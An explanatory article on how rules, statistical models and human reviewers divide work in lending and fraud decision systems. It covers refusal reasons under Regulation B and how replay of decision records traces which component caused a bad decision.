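# Separating the roles of rules, models and human reviewers in decision systems, and why overlapping roles defeat failure attribution

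## Rules, models and reviewers in one decision

Banks, insurers, welfare agencies and payment companies decide large numbers of individual cases, such as whether to grant a loan, cover a treatment, pay a benefit or block a card payment. In many of them, software checks fixed conditions, a statistical model scores the case, and staff review the cases that remain doubtful. A composite decision system combines rules, one or more models and human reviewers in this way to produce one decision about a case.

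Combining rules, models and reviewers causes trouble when a decision turns out to be wrong. Suppose a bank refuses a loan to someone who plainly qualified for it. The fault may lie in a badly written rule, a poor prediction, a careless review, a wrong figure on the application form, or the hand-off between stages. Failure attribution is the work of establishing which component, input or hand-off caused a bad decision. How well it goes depends on how the organisation divided the work between the components and what it stored about each case.

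### What each component does

A rule is a written condition that software executes, always giving the same answer for the same inputs. It can check whether an applicant is an adult, whether a card is on a list of stolen cards, or whether income reaches a set figure. *Retail Lending* (2021), a handbook for examiners at the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, includes minimum income among the usual tests of a consumer borrower's capacity to repay. A knock-out rule ends a case with a refusal when its condition is met, for example when income falls below the minimum. The people who set the policy are responsible for choosing a sensible minimum, and the rule works correctly if it applies the figure they chose.

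A model estimates something uncertain, such as the chance that a borrower will default or that a payment is fraudulent. American bank regulators distinguish models from rules in a similar way. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other agencies, defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn input data into estimates. The definition excludes simple arithmetic and deterministic rule-based software that does not apply such theories.

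One case can prove that software misapplied a rule, but it is almost no evidence that a model's estimate was wrong. Software that treats an income of $34,000 as lower than $30,000 has clearly made an error. If a model gives a borrower a 5% chance of default and the borrower defaults, the model may still be accurate, because about five in every hundred such borrowers should default. FinRegLab, an American non-profit that tests financial technology, points out in its *Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models in Consumer Credit Underwriting* (2026) that credit scores are predictions, not guarantees. It adds that scores mainly rank applicants against one another, while the actual default rate moves with the economy.

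Nor is an estimate yet a decision. In the loan system that Caetano, Davis and colleagues (2022), in *De-Risking Automated Decisions*, use as their example, the model produces a probability of repayment, and a separate step turns that probability, together with any other relevant considerations, into a loan or a refusal. The usual device for this step is a cut-off, the score at which a model's estimate becomes an action. Policy sets the cut-off. Many systems have two, as does the payment-screening design in *Trusted financial data for agentic commerce* (2026). With R as the risk score and θ₁ and θ₂ as the lower and upper cut-offs, the outcome is:

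- approve if R < θ₁
- send to review if θ₁ ≤ R < θ₂
- refuse if R ≥ θ₂

Applications that score between automatic approval and automatic refusal fall in the grey band and go to reviewers. FinRegLab gives an example using the American credit score scale of 300 to 850, where a higher score means a safer borrower. A lender might approve everyone at 700 or more, reject everyone below 600 and look further into the rest. Another lender could use the same scores and approve from 640. The first lender would then review an applicant with 650 and the second would approve the loan, even though they agree about the risk. A refusal at the cut-off can therefore be wrong because the estimate was wrong or because someone put the cut-off in the wrong place, and the two faults need different repairs.

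The width of the grey band depends partly on staffing. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (2026) proposes a framework in which a fraud department's manager tests candidate score bands against limits on risk and reviewer workload. Spot checks of automated decisions also take up reviewers' time, although they may later provide the evidence for automating more.

A reviewer is a person who examines a case and can decide it or change its result. Reviewers are meant to weigh what neither the rules nor the score captures, such as an employer's letter that explains a gap in earnings, or a payslip that looks altered. How much they add in practice is less certain. *Managers versus Machines* (2022) examined bank managers who could adjust the credit ratings that a scorecard, a simple scoring algorithm, had assigned to borrowers. The managers' final ratings differed substantially from the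 scorecard's, and the managers drew on qualitative information, especially about how well the borrower's business was run. Yet financial variables still dominated, and fairly simple machine-learning algorithms reproduced the managers' choices with an accuracy above 95%. Even without the scorecard's rating as an input, the algorithms relied on the financial variables and in effect rebuilt a version of the scorecard. These results do not show whether the managers were right, and judgement may have mattered most in the few cases that the algorithms missed. But they do suggest that a good part of a reviewer's work can duplicate what the model has already done.

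### Why organisations combine them

Each component makes up for a weakness in the others. Lenders without models often fall back on yes-or-no rules, and FinRegLab notes that rigid rules miss circumstances that would have shown whether an applicant could repay. A model can weigh many such circumstances at once, and in the same way for everybody, but only if it has the data. By one estimate for 2020, about 12.5% of American adults had too little conventional credit history for the most widely used scoring models to produce a score. A person can look at other evidence in such cases, but people are slow and expensive. According to the OCC, this is why bank managers generally prefer to automate as many applications as possible. Most decisions on unsecured loans are automatic. The handbook describes four results of automated screening: automatic approval, automatic refusal, a recommendation to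 approve and a recommendation to refuse. The recommendations generally go to a member of staff.

Fraud detection mixes the components more thoroughly. Tax, de Vries and colleagues (2021), who worked at the travel site Booking.com, describe the anti-fraud department of an online business in *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce*. Investigators examine suspicious cases, and when they find a fraud they may write a rule to catch similar ones. Their findings also become the labels from which a model learns to tell fraudulent users from genuine ones. A decision system combines the rules with the model's output and either acts at once or passes the case to an investigator. An investigator's mistaken idea of what fraud looks like can therefore reach a decision through a rule, the model or the investigator's own verdict.

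Rules and a model may also indicate different actions in the same case, so the system needs a way to choose between them. *ARMS* (2020) describes a design in which the model runs first and the rules follow. A rule may refer to the model's score (accept the payment if the probability of fraud is below 0.5) or to the payment itself (raise an alert if the amount is risky). One payment can trigger several rules with contradictory actions, so each rule has a priority. Operators can switch rules on and off at any time, so two identical payments a day apart may have different outcomes even if the model has not changed.

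### A fictional lender

In an invented example, a lender receives 10,000 personal loan applications a month. Under a knock-out rule, the lender refuses the 2,000 applicants with incomes below $30,000. The model estimates the chance of default for the other 8,000. Using two cut-offs on that estimate, the lender automatically approves 5,000 and automatically refuses 2,000. The remaining 1,000 fall in the grey band between the cut-offs, where reviewers approve 600 and refuse 400.

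| Stage | Applications received | Approved | Refused | Passed on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knock-out rule (income of at least $30,000) | 10,000 | 0 | 2,000 | 8,000 |
| Model with two cut-offs | 8,000 | 5,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Reviewers | 1,000 | 600 | 400 | 0 |
| Whole process | 10,000 | 5,600 | 4,400 | |

Staff never see 9,000 of the 10,000 applications. The 4,400 refused applicants all receive the same answer, although 2,000 failed the income rule, 2,000 had too high a predicted risk, and 400 were refused by a reviewer. The 2,000 who failed the income rule never received a score, so the lender does not know what risk the model would have predicted for them.

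### Bad outcomes and bad decisions

A loan can default even if the decision to approve it was sound, so investigators need to establish that there was a fault before they look for the component responsible. Suppose the lender's 5,000 automatic approvals have an average estimated default risk of 4%, and the estimates are accurate. About 200 of those borrowers will default. The lender accepted that number when it set the cut-off, and an investigator who reviews those 200 files will not find a mistake that explains the defaults.

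A bad decision is one that broke policy, used false data or rested on a faulty estimate. Each can happen at the fictional lender:

- A software fault lets through an applicant with an income of $27,000. The approval broke policy, even if she repays every instalment on time.
- A clerk types $24,000 for an applicant who earns $34,000, and the knock-out rule refuses him. The rule worked as written, on a false figure.
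- The model treats a missing record of debts as if it meant no debts. It underestimates the risk for some applicants, and the lender approves loans that its own cut-off should have stopped.

People find it hard to judge a decision separately from its outcome. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) asked 20 students to rate the thinking behind a series of medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician went ahead with a heart operation with an 8% death rate. The students rated the decision 0.85 on average when the patient lived and −0.05 when he died, although the odds were the same. Across all the matched pairs, a good outcome raised the rating by 0.70. In the later experiments, participants who were asked felt that outcomes should not count, but outcomes still affected their ratings. Twenty students are a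 small sample, but a pre-registered replication with 692 participants, *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023), reports the same effect.

Outcomes are still useful as evidence, and Baron and Hershey accept that the results of many similar decisions can correct a belief about probabilities. If 450 of the 5,000 automatic approvals default instead of about 200, the lender has good reason to suspect its estimates or to ask whether the economy has worsened. But this check works only for approvals. A refused applicant has no loan to default on, so the lender never sees the outcomes of its 4,400 refusals and can judge them only by how they were made. Tax and colleagues describe a similar gap in fraud work, where automatically blocking a payment prevents the later report that would have shown whether it was fraudulent.

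A good result can also hide a fault. If the model wrongly rates an applicant as safe, the applicant may be approved and still repay, or a second error elsewhere in the process may cancel the first. *CredWise* (2026), a system that prepares credit assessments for a human reviewer, allows for this by testing its parts separately. For instance, it tests the prediction model on data from a later period and the search for relevant policy passages on queries with known answers.

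Suppose a reviewer approves a loan because of a forged payslip that would have fooled anyone. Decision analysts commonly judge a decision by what the decision-maker knew at the time, and by that standard the reviewer decided well. The National Academies' *Advancing the Art and Science of Decision-Making* (2026) also warns against judging decisions by their results, but it lists agreement with the facts among the marks of a good decision, and this approval lacked it. The standard that includes factual accuracy is more useful for failure attribution. It counts the approval as a bad decision because it used false data, and the payslip is what an investigator needs to find. Whether the reviewer should have spotted the forgery is a separate question about blame.

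### Cause and blame

The cause of a bad decision is whatever would have had to be different for the decision to come out right. An investigator can sometimes test this directly by rerunning the case with one thing changed. Blame concerns who should answer for the failure, legally or morally. It depends on people's duties, what they could have known and how much care they took, none of which such a test covers.

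Cause and responsibility often differ. The clerk's slip caused the refusal of the man who earns $34,000, but the lender may be the one that owes him a remedy. A manager who skips the model's yearly check deserves criticism even if the check would have found nothing and skipping it caused no bad decision. A model can cause a failure but cannot be legally to blame for it, because algorithms, as Caetano and colleagues note, are not legal subjects. The OCC holds that a bank keeps its obligation to comply with the law even when a broker or a car dealer brings in the loan.

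The cause of a failure can also lie further back than the rules, the model or the reviewers. Caetano and colleagues list where human decisions go wrong: the organisation's strategy, the rules managers write to carry it out, the staff who fail to follow those rules, and the discretion staff use where no rule applies. At the fictional lender, a board that demands faster growth may lead managers to loosen the cut-off for automatic approval. The model's estimates remain as accurate as before, and the software applies the new cut-off exactly. If the new cut-off admits borrowers whom the lender's credit policy excludes, the cause is the change to the cut-off, and much of the blame may belong to the board, even though it reviewed no applications.

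## What it means for the roles to be separate

A component has a role, as the term is used here, when it alone has the authority to answer a particular question about a case and there is a standard for telling whether its answer was right. The fictional lender could have a rules engine, a scoring model and a review team without separating their roles, because all three may be judging whether the applicant will repay, and the file may show only the final answer. If the lender's board pushes managers to loosen the cut-off, an investigator will find the cause only if the lender treats the cut-off as distinct from the model and records who moved it.

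### Five conditions

Roles in a composite decision system are separate when all of the following hold:

1. Each question about a case has exactly one component with the authority to answer it.
2. Each component has its own standard of correctness.
3. The system records each component's output before the next component acts.
4. Each component has a named owner, meaning a person or post that answers for it.
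5. A component can change another component's result only through a documented channel.

In symbols, the first condition means that for every question q and case x, exactly one component a(q, x) has authority. One component may hold several questions, and the holder may differ from case to case. Sommerville, in *Models for Responsibility Assignment*, gives the example of a university where a secretary decides on applicants with standard qualifications and passes the unusual ones to the admissions officer, so each applicant still has one decider. Sommerville also describes two ways the condition can fail: an exception may arrive that nobody has the job of handling, because designers planned only for normal cases, or two parties may both believe a task is theirs. Two parties who understand the task the same way merely waste effort, but if they understand it differently they produce inconsistent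 information.

A good test of the first condition is whether the two roles' answers can contradict each other. Wording the questions differently is not enough, because an organisation could then meet the condition on paper by having the model answer "what does the model expect?" and the reviewer answer "what does the reviewer expect?". If the model predicts that an applicant will repay and the reviewer predicts that she will default, one of them must be wrong, so they are answering the same question. A rule that finds her income too low and a model that gives her a 3% chance of default are answering different questions, because both can be right.

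Rules, models and reviewers answer different questions, so each has a different standard of correctness. A rule has to match the written policy, and a model's estimates have to match the results of many similar cases. The Federal Reserve guidance calls this comparison with results "outcomes analysis" and notes that a model that drifts too far from expectations may need adjusting or rebuilding. A reviewer's standard is harder to write down, but it can at least include the documents the reviewer had to examine and the grounds for a decision that policy allows.

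Owners are necessary because software cannot take the blame for a failure it causes. Sommerville adds that whoever judges a failure needs evidence of what each party did, such as a log of who entered a building. The Federal Reserve guidance recommends naming the people responsible for developing, validating and monitoring a model, although supervisors do not criticize banks merely for not following the guidance.

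Separate roles still allow overrides, provided they go through a documented channel. A reviewer can replace a refusal using a form that stores the old result, the new one and the reason, but an administrator who edits the score in the database bypasses that channel. The reviewer must also decide a different question from the one already assigned to another component. Whether policy allows an exception for this applicant is a separate question. If she works out the applicant's eligibility again, she duplicates another component's role, and recording the override on the form doesn't remove the overlap.

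### Reasons for refusal under Regulation B

American credit law relies on a similar separation, because a lender that refuses an applicant has to be able to tell the applicant why. Regulation B implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, and its section 1002.9(b)(2) deals with the statement of reasons. The official commentary from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, requires the reasons to describe accurately the factors that the lender actually considered or scored. Where they must come from depends on the route to the refusal:

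| Route to the refusal | Source of the reasons |
|---|---|
| Credit scoring | Factors actually scored, leaving out no principal reason |
| Judgmental assessment | Factors in the applicant's record that the person deciding actually reviewed |
| Applicant passes the scoring stage, then fails a judgmental assessment | Factors reviewed judgmentally, even if the score also used them |
| Score falls in a grey band, then a judgmental assessment leads to refusal | Both components |
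| Automatic-denial factor, such as bankruptcy or being a minor | That specific factor |

Under the commentary's general principle for systems that combine scoring with judgement, the reasons for a refusal must come from the component that the applicant failed. Suppose an applicant's debts lower her score, but she still passes. A loan officer then looks at the same debts and refuses her. The reasons must come from the officer's assessment, even though the debts also went into the score.

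The fictional lender should therefore tell the 2,000 applicants below the income minimum that income was the reason. It should tell the 2,000 it refused at the cut-off which scored factors counted against them. The 400 applicants reviewers refused were all in the grey band, so their reasons must come from both the model and the reviewer. A lender that records only "refused" cannot reliably tell these groups apart.

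The grey-band provision also shows a limit of the principle. Neither the score nor the reviewer decided the case alone, so the commentary requires the lender to give reasons from both, but not to work out which was decisive.

A lender also doesn't have to explain in the notice how or why a factor hurt the applicant, so it can list "length of residence" without adding that the period was too short. The man whose income the clerk typed as $24,000 would receive a notice listing "income". The notice would correctly identify the rule he failed, and he might spot the mistake and complain, but it would not identify the clerk's error as the cause.

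The CFPB commentary also separates a credit score from the decision that a lender bases on it. The Fair Credit Reporting Act, a separate statute, requires a lender that used a credit score to disclose the key factors that lowered it, but the commentary states that this disclosure does not satisfy the duty to give specific reasons for a refusal. Regulation B changed on July 21, 2026, but the three changes listed in *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, by the law firm Cooley, concern disparate impact, the discouragement of applicants and special-purpose credit programmes, not reasons for refusal.

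### Three neighbouring ideas

Code is modular when it consists of parts with defined connections, so that programmers can replace one part without rewriting the others. Modularity makes it easier to record outputs separately, but two modules can still both estimate whether a borrower will repay. Conversely, a badly organised program can use a rule and a model for different questions, and an investigator can tell them apart if the program stores both results.

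Accountants use segregation of duties to stop one person from both committing and hiding a fraud. The employee who approves a payment, for example, should not also send it and reconcile the bank statement. Segregation of duties divides power among people, whereas separating roles divides questions among components. The two can conflict, because requiring two signatures on a large payment protects a company against fraud by having two people answer the same question.

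Explainability concerns what happens inside a model, usually which inputs pushed an estimate up or down. An explanation of the score is of little use to an applicant whom a knock-out rule refused before the model ran. And even where the model did decide, the explanation depends on the method. The CFPB commentary accepts two ways of choosing the reasons for a refusal based on a score. A lender may look for the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of applicants who scored at or just above the pass mark, or furthest below the average of all applicants. Take an invented scorecard with three factors:

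| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of those just passing | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment record | 30 | 40 | 55 |
| Debt relative to income | 25 | 45 | 40 |
| Length of credit history | 10 | 15 | 20 |

The applicant's largest shortfall is 20 points for debt when compared with those who just passed, and 25 points for payment record when compared with all applicants. The leading reason changes with the comparison, but the scoring stage refused the applicant in both cases. An investigator can establish which component decided from the record alone, without choosing an explanation method.

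### Which questions suit which component

The conditions do not determine which role should answer which question. *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of the textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning*, helps with this by examining what each use of automation can justify. It describes software that applies rules people have already written, models that imitate past human decisions, and models that predict an outcome of interest.

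Software that applies existing rules suits eligibility decisions, where a law, contract or policy has already fixed the answer. Its advantage is consistency, but it cannot make a poor policy reasonable. The chapter warns that programmers who meet an ambiguous policy may settle the ambiguity themselves, which in effect makes them the policymakers. Rules also leave no place for facts that nobody foresaw. In one assessment for state-funded care, a form asked about foot problems, and the assessor entered none because the person was an amputee. A reviewer is suited to judging whether the form has missed something relevant, provided the reviewer has a way to act on the answer.

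Prediction suits questions about the future that no policy can settle, such as who is likely to default. Using a factor in the model is then justified because it helps to predict the outcome, but only if the organisation chose the right outcome to predict. The chapter discusses a health system whose algorithm selected patients for extra care by predicting their medical costs. The algorithm underestimated how much Black patients would benefit, because their care cost less than that of equally sick patients of other races. The model may have predicted costs well, but choosing costs as the target was a policy decision, and someone outside the modelling team needs to be responsible for it.

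People do not necessarily write better policies when they leave prediction out. The chapter also cites research by Johnson and Zhang on housing assistance, where authorities put veterans ahead of households with especially heavy rents. Helping those households seems closer to the purpose of the scheme, but the rule-makers seldom gave their reasons. Anyone building a predictive model has to state a target, which others can then dispute.

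Imitation models are the hardest to assign a role. A model trained on past decisions predicts what staff would have decided, and it counts as correct when its output matches their decisions. Essay-marking software, the textbook's example, may match teachers' grades by rewarding sophisticated vocabulary, which often accompanies good writing, and still be poor at assessing whether an argument makes sense. An imitation model can reasonably sort files into queues for different specialists, but it is a poor choice for deciding eligibility because it would learn past mistakes along with the policy and score well for repeating them. It also cannot serve as a check on the reviewers whose decisions trained it.

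### Hard cases

The cut-off is a rule applied to the model's output, and it belongs to whoever owns credit policy. More data on defaults can improve the model's estimate, but it can't determine how much risk is acceptable. The cut-off can look like part of the model because modellers often calculate it and the same software applies it.

Some systems adjust their thresholds automatically, which makes it less clear who owns them. *AI-Assisted Workflow Optimization and Automation in the Compliance Technology Field* (Zhong, 2026) describes such a design for checking new bank customers, with illustrative examples but no controlled test. In one example, false alarms rise to 3.1%, so the software lowers the threshold for human review from 0.88 to 0.84. This sends 22% of cases to reviewers and brings false alarms back to the 2% target. Two identical customers checked an hour apart could therefore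 be routed differently. Roles can stay separate if a named person owns the target and the limits of adjustment, and if each case record includes the threshold in force at the time.

The same design has layers for legal requirements, internal policy and model scores, and a legal rejection overrides everything else. When false alarms increase, operators change the risk threshold and the threshold for matching names against a sanctions list, but not the legal rules. Zhong presents this as keeping the law out of day-to-day tuning, which is true of the risk threshold but not of the name-matching threshold. The system rejects anyone who matches, so operators who change the name-matching threshold can change whom the legal rule rejects without editing the rule. That threshold should therefore have the same owner as the rule.

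A rule can also take its input from a model. Suppose the fictional lender estimates income from bank transactions when an applicant has no payslip, and then applies its $30,000 minimum. The model answers "what is this person's income?" and the rule answers "is that figure at least $30,000?". They cannot contradict each other, because the rule simply accepts the figure. The roles are separate, but the rule no longer gives the certainty that people expect from a rule. If the estimates are right on average and their errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of $3,000, an applicant who really earns $31,000 fails with probability

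Φ((30,000 − 31,000) / 3,000) = Φ(−0.33) ≈ 0.37

where Φ gives the share of a normal distribution below a given value. An applicant who earns $28,000 passes about a quarter of the time. The software has applied the rule perfectly in every one of these cases. To find the fault, an investigator needs a record that marks the figure as an estimate and names the model version that produced it. Whoever owns the rule also has to decide how much uncertainty it can tolerate, for instance by asking for documents when the estimate is close to the minimum.

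The constraints inside a model can include policy as well as aids to prediction. A lender may require that, other things equal, the predicted risk never falls when an applicant's debts rise. This constraint helps the model predict risk, and the modellers can own it. But a constraint that gives every applicant under 18 the highest possible risk score is an eligibility rule in the form of a prediction, and the record would not show that it had been applied. One test is whether the organisation would keep the constraint even if it made the predictions worse. If so, the constraint is policy and should normally become a separate rule with its own recorded result.

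Constraints on how a model may reach its answer, such as a ban on using religion as an input, are an exception. The organisation would keep the ban even if it made the model less accurate, so the ban is policy by that test. But it cannot become a separate rule, because it does not answer any question about an individual case. Someone responsible for compliance can own the ban and test the whole model against it.

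Data corrections by reviewers are hard to classify because the same kind of edit can serve two different purposes. In one file, a reviewer compares the payslip with the form and changes $24,000 to $34,000. She is recording what the document shows, so the rule should run again on the new figure, as should the model if it uses income. In another file, she changes $29,500 to $30,000 because the applicant seems dependable. This is an override entered as a correction, and it leaves a false income in the record that the model could later be trained on. If the system requires a supporting document for each correction and keeps the old value, an investigator can distinguish the two. A reviewer who thinks the applicant deserves a loan despite the rule needs a separate way to request an exception.

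### The objection from outdated lists

A division of labour between people and machines can rest on little more than a belief about what each does best. In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts listed these strengths for air traffic control, with machines better at routine work and people better at improvising. Engineers call this approach MABA-MABA, for "men are better at" and "machines are better at". In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) call it a trap for lawmakers. They accept that the lists contain some truth, but object that adding a person to an automated process creates a new system with its own failures. They also object that automation changes the work left to the person, often into something people do badly, such as staying alert while nothing happens.

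One example is the 2017 collision between the destroyer USS John S. McCain and another vessel, which killed ten sailors. The captain was using the navigation system in manual mode, unaware that this removed safeguards and let helmsmen transfer steering control without realising it. A notice showed which station had control, but the type was so small that neither helmsman saw that the wrong station had it. Calling this human error or machine error would leave out the unnoticed transfer of steering control.

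Experiments on joint performance give the objection some support. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) distinguishes augmentation, where a person with AI does better than the person alone, from synergy, where the pair does better than either alone. In 2024 Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. On average, they found augmentation, but the pairs did worse than the better of the two alone. According to the summary in *Confirmation bias* (2025), the losses came in decision tasks, while content-creation tasks showed gains. Pairs tended to beat both parties when the person alone was better than the AI, and to fall short of the AI when the AI was better. The studies from 2022 and 2023 alone showed no overall effect in either direction.

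*AutoAnalysis* (2026), a much larger update by the same research group, reports a similar pattern. It measures the difference between two average performances in standard deviations, written as g. Across 1,955 results, people with AI outperformed people alone by g = 0.53. Only 171 of those results also tested the AI alone, and in them the pairs did worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone, by g = 0.35 (95% confidence interval 0.18 to 0.52). That interval includes the 2024 shortfall of 0.23, so there is no firm sign that pairs have become worse. Results varied greatly between experiments, so the average is a poor guide to how any particular lender's reviewers will perform.

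A reviewer who sees software's answers can be more accurate than she is alone and still less accurate than the software. Suppose the software and the reviewer separately judge whether 1,000 payslips are genuine, and a tester knows the correct answers. Both are right on 650, only the software on 150, only the reviewer on 100, and neither on the last 100, so the software scores 800 and the reviewer 750. The reviewer then sees the software's answers and makes the final call. Assume that she stays right on the 650 and wrong on the 100 that both missed. If she corrects r of the software's mistakes and wrongly overturns l of its correct answers, the pair scores 800 + r − l. With r = 60 and l = 70, the pair scores 790, between the reviewer's 750 and the software's 800.

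The outcome therefore depends on whether she can tell which of the software's answers to distrust. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) derives formal conditions for synergy and likewise concludes that synergy depends on each party's ability to identify and correct the other's errors. In seven clinical case studies, it also finds what it calls a "dominance trap", in which people may stop making helpful corrections when the algorithm is much stronger than they are.

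Feedback may help people learn when to intervene. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analysed the 74 studies in the 2024 meta-analysis and found tentative evidence of higher synergy where participants learned the outcomes of their cases. Explanations of the AI's advice were associated with positive synergy when participants also had this feedback, and with negative synergy when they did not. These comparisons are between studies that may differ in other ways, but they are discouraging for lending, where reviewers get no such feedback on the applications they refuse.

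The reply to this objection is that separation requires each question to have one decider but doesn't specify who that should be. None of the five conditions mentions human or machine strengths. A lender could assign payslip checks to software this year and to staff next year, and meet the conditions in both years. This reply is also consistent with the experiments, most of which gave the person and the AI the same question. Their results are evidence against assuming that a second opinion will improve a decision. They do not test a system in which the model estimates risk and the reviewer establishes whether a document is genuine, so they cannot show that such a system would be more accurate.

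The reply does not fully answer the point about interaction. On the McCain, only one station controlled the steering at a time, but the ship still crashed because the crew did not know which one. A log of transfers would have helped investigators more than it would have helped the helmsmen. Separating roles makes a failure easier to trace, but operators also need the screens, training and time to use their authority.

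Crootof and colleagues' first recommendation is that lawmakers state what a human in the process is for, because a person who is there to correct errors needs the power to change the result, while one who is there to justify the result needs to understand it. They list nine purposes, including slowing a process down, preserving a job and taking the blame. Some of these can be legitimate, but a person who serves only such a purpose answers no question about the case, and if that person signs the file, the record will wrongly suggest that they made a judgement about it.

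Accuracy may also matter less than who ought to decide. The same authors suggest that even if an algorithm could predict reoffending better than a judge, the defendant's dignity might be a reason to leave sentencing with the judge. Where accuracy matters most, measurements are a better guide than a general list of strengths. Michigan's unemployment agency used software called MIDAS to accuse people of fraud without human involvement. A later audit found that 93% of these findings were wrong, compared with 44% of those in which a human reviewer had taken part. The two groups of cases may have differed, so the gap is not an exact measure of what the reviewers contributed. After a lawsuit, the state agreed to involve a person in every finding of fraud, although many of the findings with human review had also been wrong.

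## Finding the component that caused a bad decision

An error rate such as Michigan's 93% shows that a process fails, but repairing the process requires finding out what went wrong in individual cases. When rules, models and human reviewers have separate roles, an investigator can check each component separately against its own standard of correctness.

The investigator starts with the decision record, meaning everything the organisation stored about the case. The record shows which stages the case reached, and so which checks apply. An applicant whom a knock-out rule refused, for instance, has no score to examine. A case that went through every stage needs six checks, in this order:

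| Check | Compare it with | Example of a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Input data | Payslips, bank statements and other original sources | A clerk mistyped an income |
| Rule | The written policy in force that day | The software refuses people who earn exactly $30,000, although the policy admits them |
| Model | The version and behaviour that testers approved | The lender is running an outdated version |
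| Cut-off | The figure that the owner of credit policy approved | Someone entered 8% instead of 10% |
| Hand-offs | What the receiving component expects | The model sends a risk of 7%, and the next program reads it as 700% |
| Reviewer | The documents the reviewer had to examine and the grounds that policy allows | The reviewer never opened an employer's letter |

Investigators check the data first because a correct rule and an accurate model can both give the wrong answer when the income on file is false. The early checks also tend to be quicker and more conclusive. Comparing a payslip with a form takes minutes, while people may never agree on whether a reviewer used good judgement. An investigator who finds a fault should still finish the list of checks, since that fault may not have affected the decision or may be one of several.

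### Replay and the "but for" test

A clerk might enter an applicant's $64,000 income as $46,000. Both figures clear the $30,000 minimum, so if the model doesn't use income, the error doesn't affect the decision. Investigators can tell harmless faults from causes with the "but for" test from law, under which a fault is a cause if the outcome would not have happened without it. *Bostock v. Clayton County*, a 2020 U.S. Supreme Court ruling on workplace discrimination, describes the test as changing one thing at a time to see whether the outcome changes.

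A court has to imagine the changed version of events. A lender can often run it, because its rules and models are software. Replay means running a past case again with one component or input changed. It is best to begin with a rerun that changes nothing. If that rerun does not give the stored decision, the record lacks something that affected the case, and the investigator cannot trust any further reruns. Otherwise the investigator replaces the suspect part with a correct one and leaves everything else alone. Write D for the decision that inputs x, rules r, model m and cut-offs c produce together. An error in the inputs caused a refusal if

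D(x, r, m, c) = refuse, but D(x*, r, m, c) ≠ refuse

where x* is the same file with the error corrected.

Suppose the fictional lender refuses an applicant who earns $38,000 because her file lists her income as $28,000. The record shows that the knock-out rule ended the case and that the minimum income was $30,000 that day. Rerunning the rule on $28,000 correctly gives a refusal. Her payslip shows $38,000, and she passes the rule with that figure, so the error was in the data.

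She would also have passed if the minimum had been $25,000, so an investigator who used the test carelessly would blame the rule too. But the test requires replacing a component with its correct version. A rule is correct when it matches the written policy, and the software had already applied the policy's minimum of $30,000, so correcting the rule would not have changed the decision. Someone may still think that minimum is too high, but that is a disagreement with the policy.

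The replay does not show that she would have got the loan. The model never scored her, so to find out, the lender would have to run the version of the model it was using that week on her credit history as it stood then. The lender may not have that history, because it had no reason to order a credit report once the rule had refused her. The investigator should also ask how $28,000 got into the file. If scanning software misread the payslip, other applicants' files may contain the same kind of error, and the lender can search for them.

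More than one fault can pass the test, and the Supreme Court notes in its opinion that events often have several but-for causes. Suppose a lender's policy is to refuse applicants automatically at a default risk of 10% or more, but someone has entered 8% in the software. A programming error in the model then raises an applicant's estimate from 7% to 9%, and the lender refuses him. Both faults caused the automatic refusal, because correcting either one would have prevented it: his correct estimate of 7% is below the mistaken cut-off, and his mistaken estimate of 9% is below the correct one. When either of two faults would have been enough alone to cause the bad decision, which philosophers call overdetermination, correcting one at a time reveals neither, because the other still produces the same decision.

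### What the decision record must contain

Replay depends on having the data as it stood at the time. A credit report ordered today includes debts that the applicant has taken on since the decision, so a rerun with today's report tests a different case. To replay a decision, the lender needs a record of:

- every input as it stood at the time, with its source and the old value of anything that someone corrected
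- the version of each rule that ran, and its result
- the model's version, the exact values it received and the estimate it produced
- the cut-offs in force
- the order in which the components ran and the way the software combined their results
- anything a reviewer changed, with the reviewer's identity and reasons
- the final decision and the time of each step

Organisations often have much of this information, but in different places. The software that runs the model records estimates, the rules engine records rules, and a third system records technical faults. Solozobov (2026), in *Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems*, calls this the "Fragmented Trace Problem" and proposes a format that combines the information about each decision in one record. In Solozobov's own survey of more than 25 existing formats, none covered everything. With separate logs, an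 investigator has to match entries by time and case number, and may find that one system has already deleted its entries.

Practical demands can also conflict with replay. The proposed format allows three levels of detail, so that very busy systems can keep short records. The shortest contains the final output and whether a person overrode it, but it can leave out the rules that ran and the model's estimate. A lender that keeps only short records for routine refusals cannot replay them. The format also recommends storing personal data as hashes, which are codes computed from the data that reveal whether anyone has altered it. This protects privacy, but nobody can run an income rule on a hash, so the lender must also store the original figures securely.

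The software seals each record once it is complete and puts later information, such as whether the borrower repaid, in a linked record. This is particularly useful to investigators because nobody can then change $28,000 to $38,000 in the original and erase the evidence of the mistake.

Logs that meet the legal minimum may not be enough to trace a bad decision. The European Union's AI Act requires logs from high-risk systems to be kept for at least six months but, as Solozobov points out, doesn't specify a data format. A lender that deleted its records after six months couldn't replay its decision if the loan defaulted in its second year.

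A complete record can also be false. Brandes (2026), in *Record Sufficiency*, made 164 copies of three invented decision records, put one defect in each copy, and ran automatic checks on them. A basic format check caught all 51 copies that lacked a required section and none of the other 113. Additional checks caught defects such as empty fields and contradictory dates. But no check of the record alone can distinguish a true record from a false one of the same form. If a record names a reviewer who never saw the case, the investigator needs outside evidence, such as a login history that someone else keeps.

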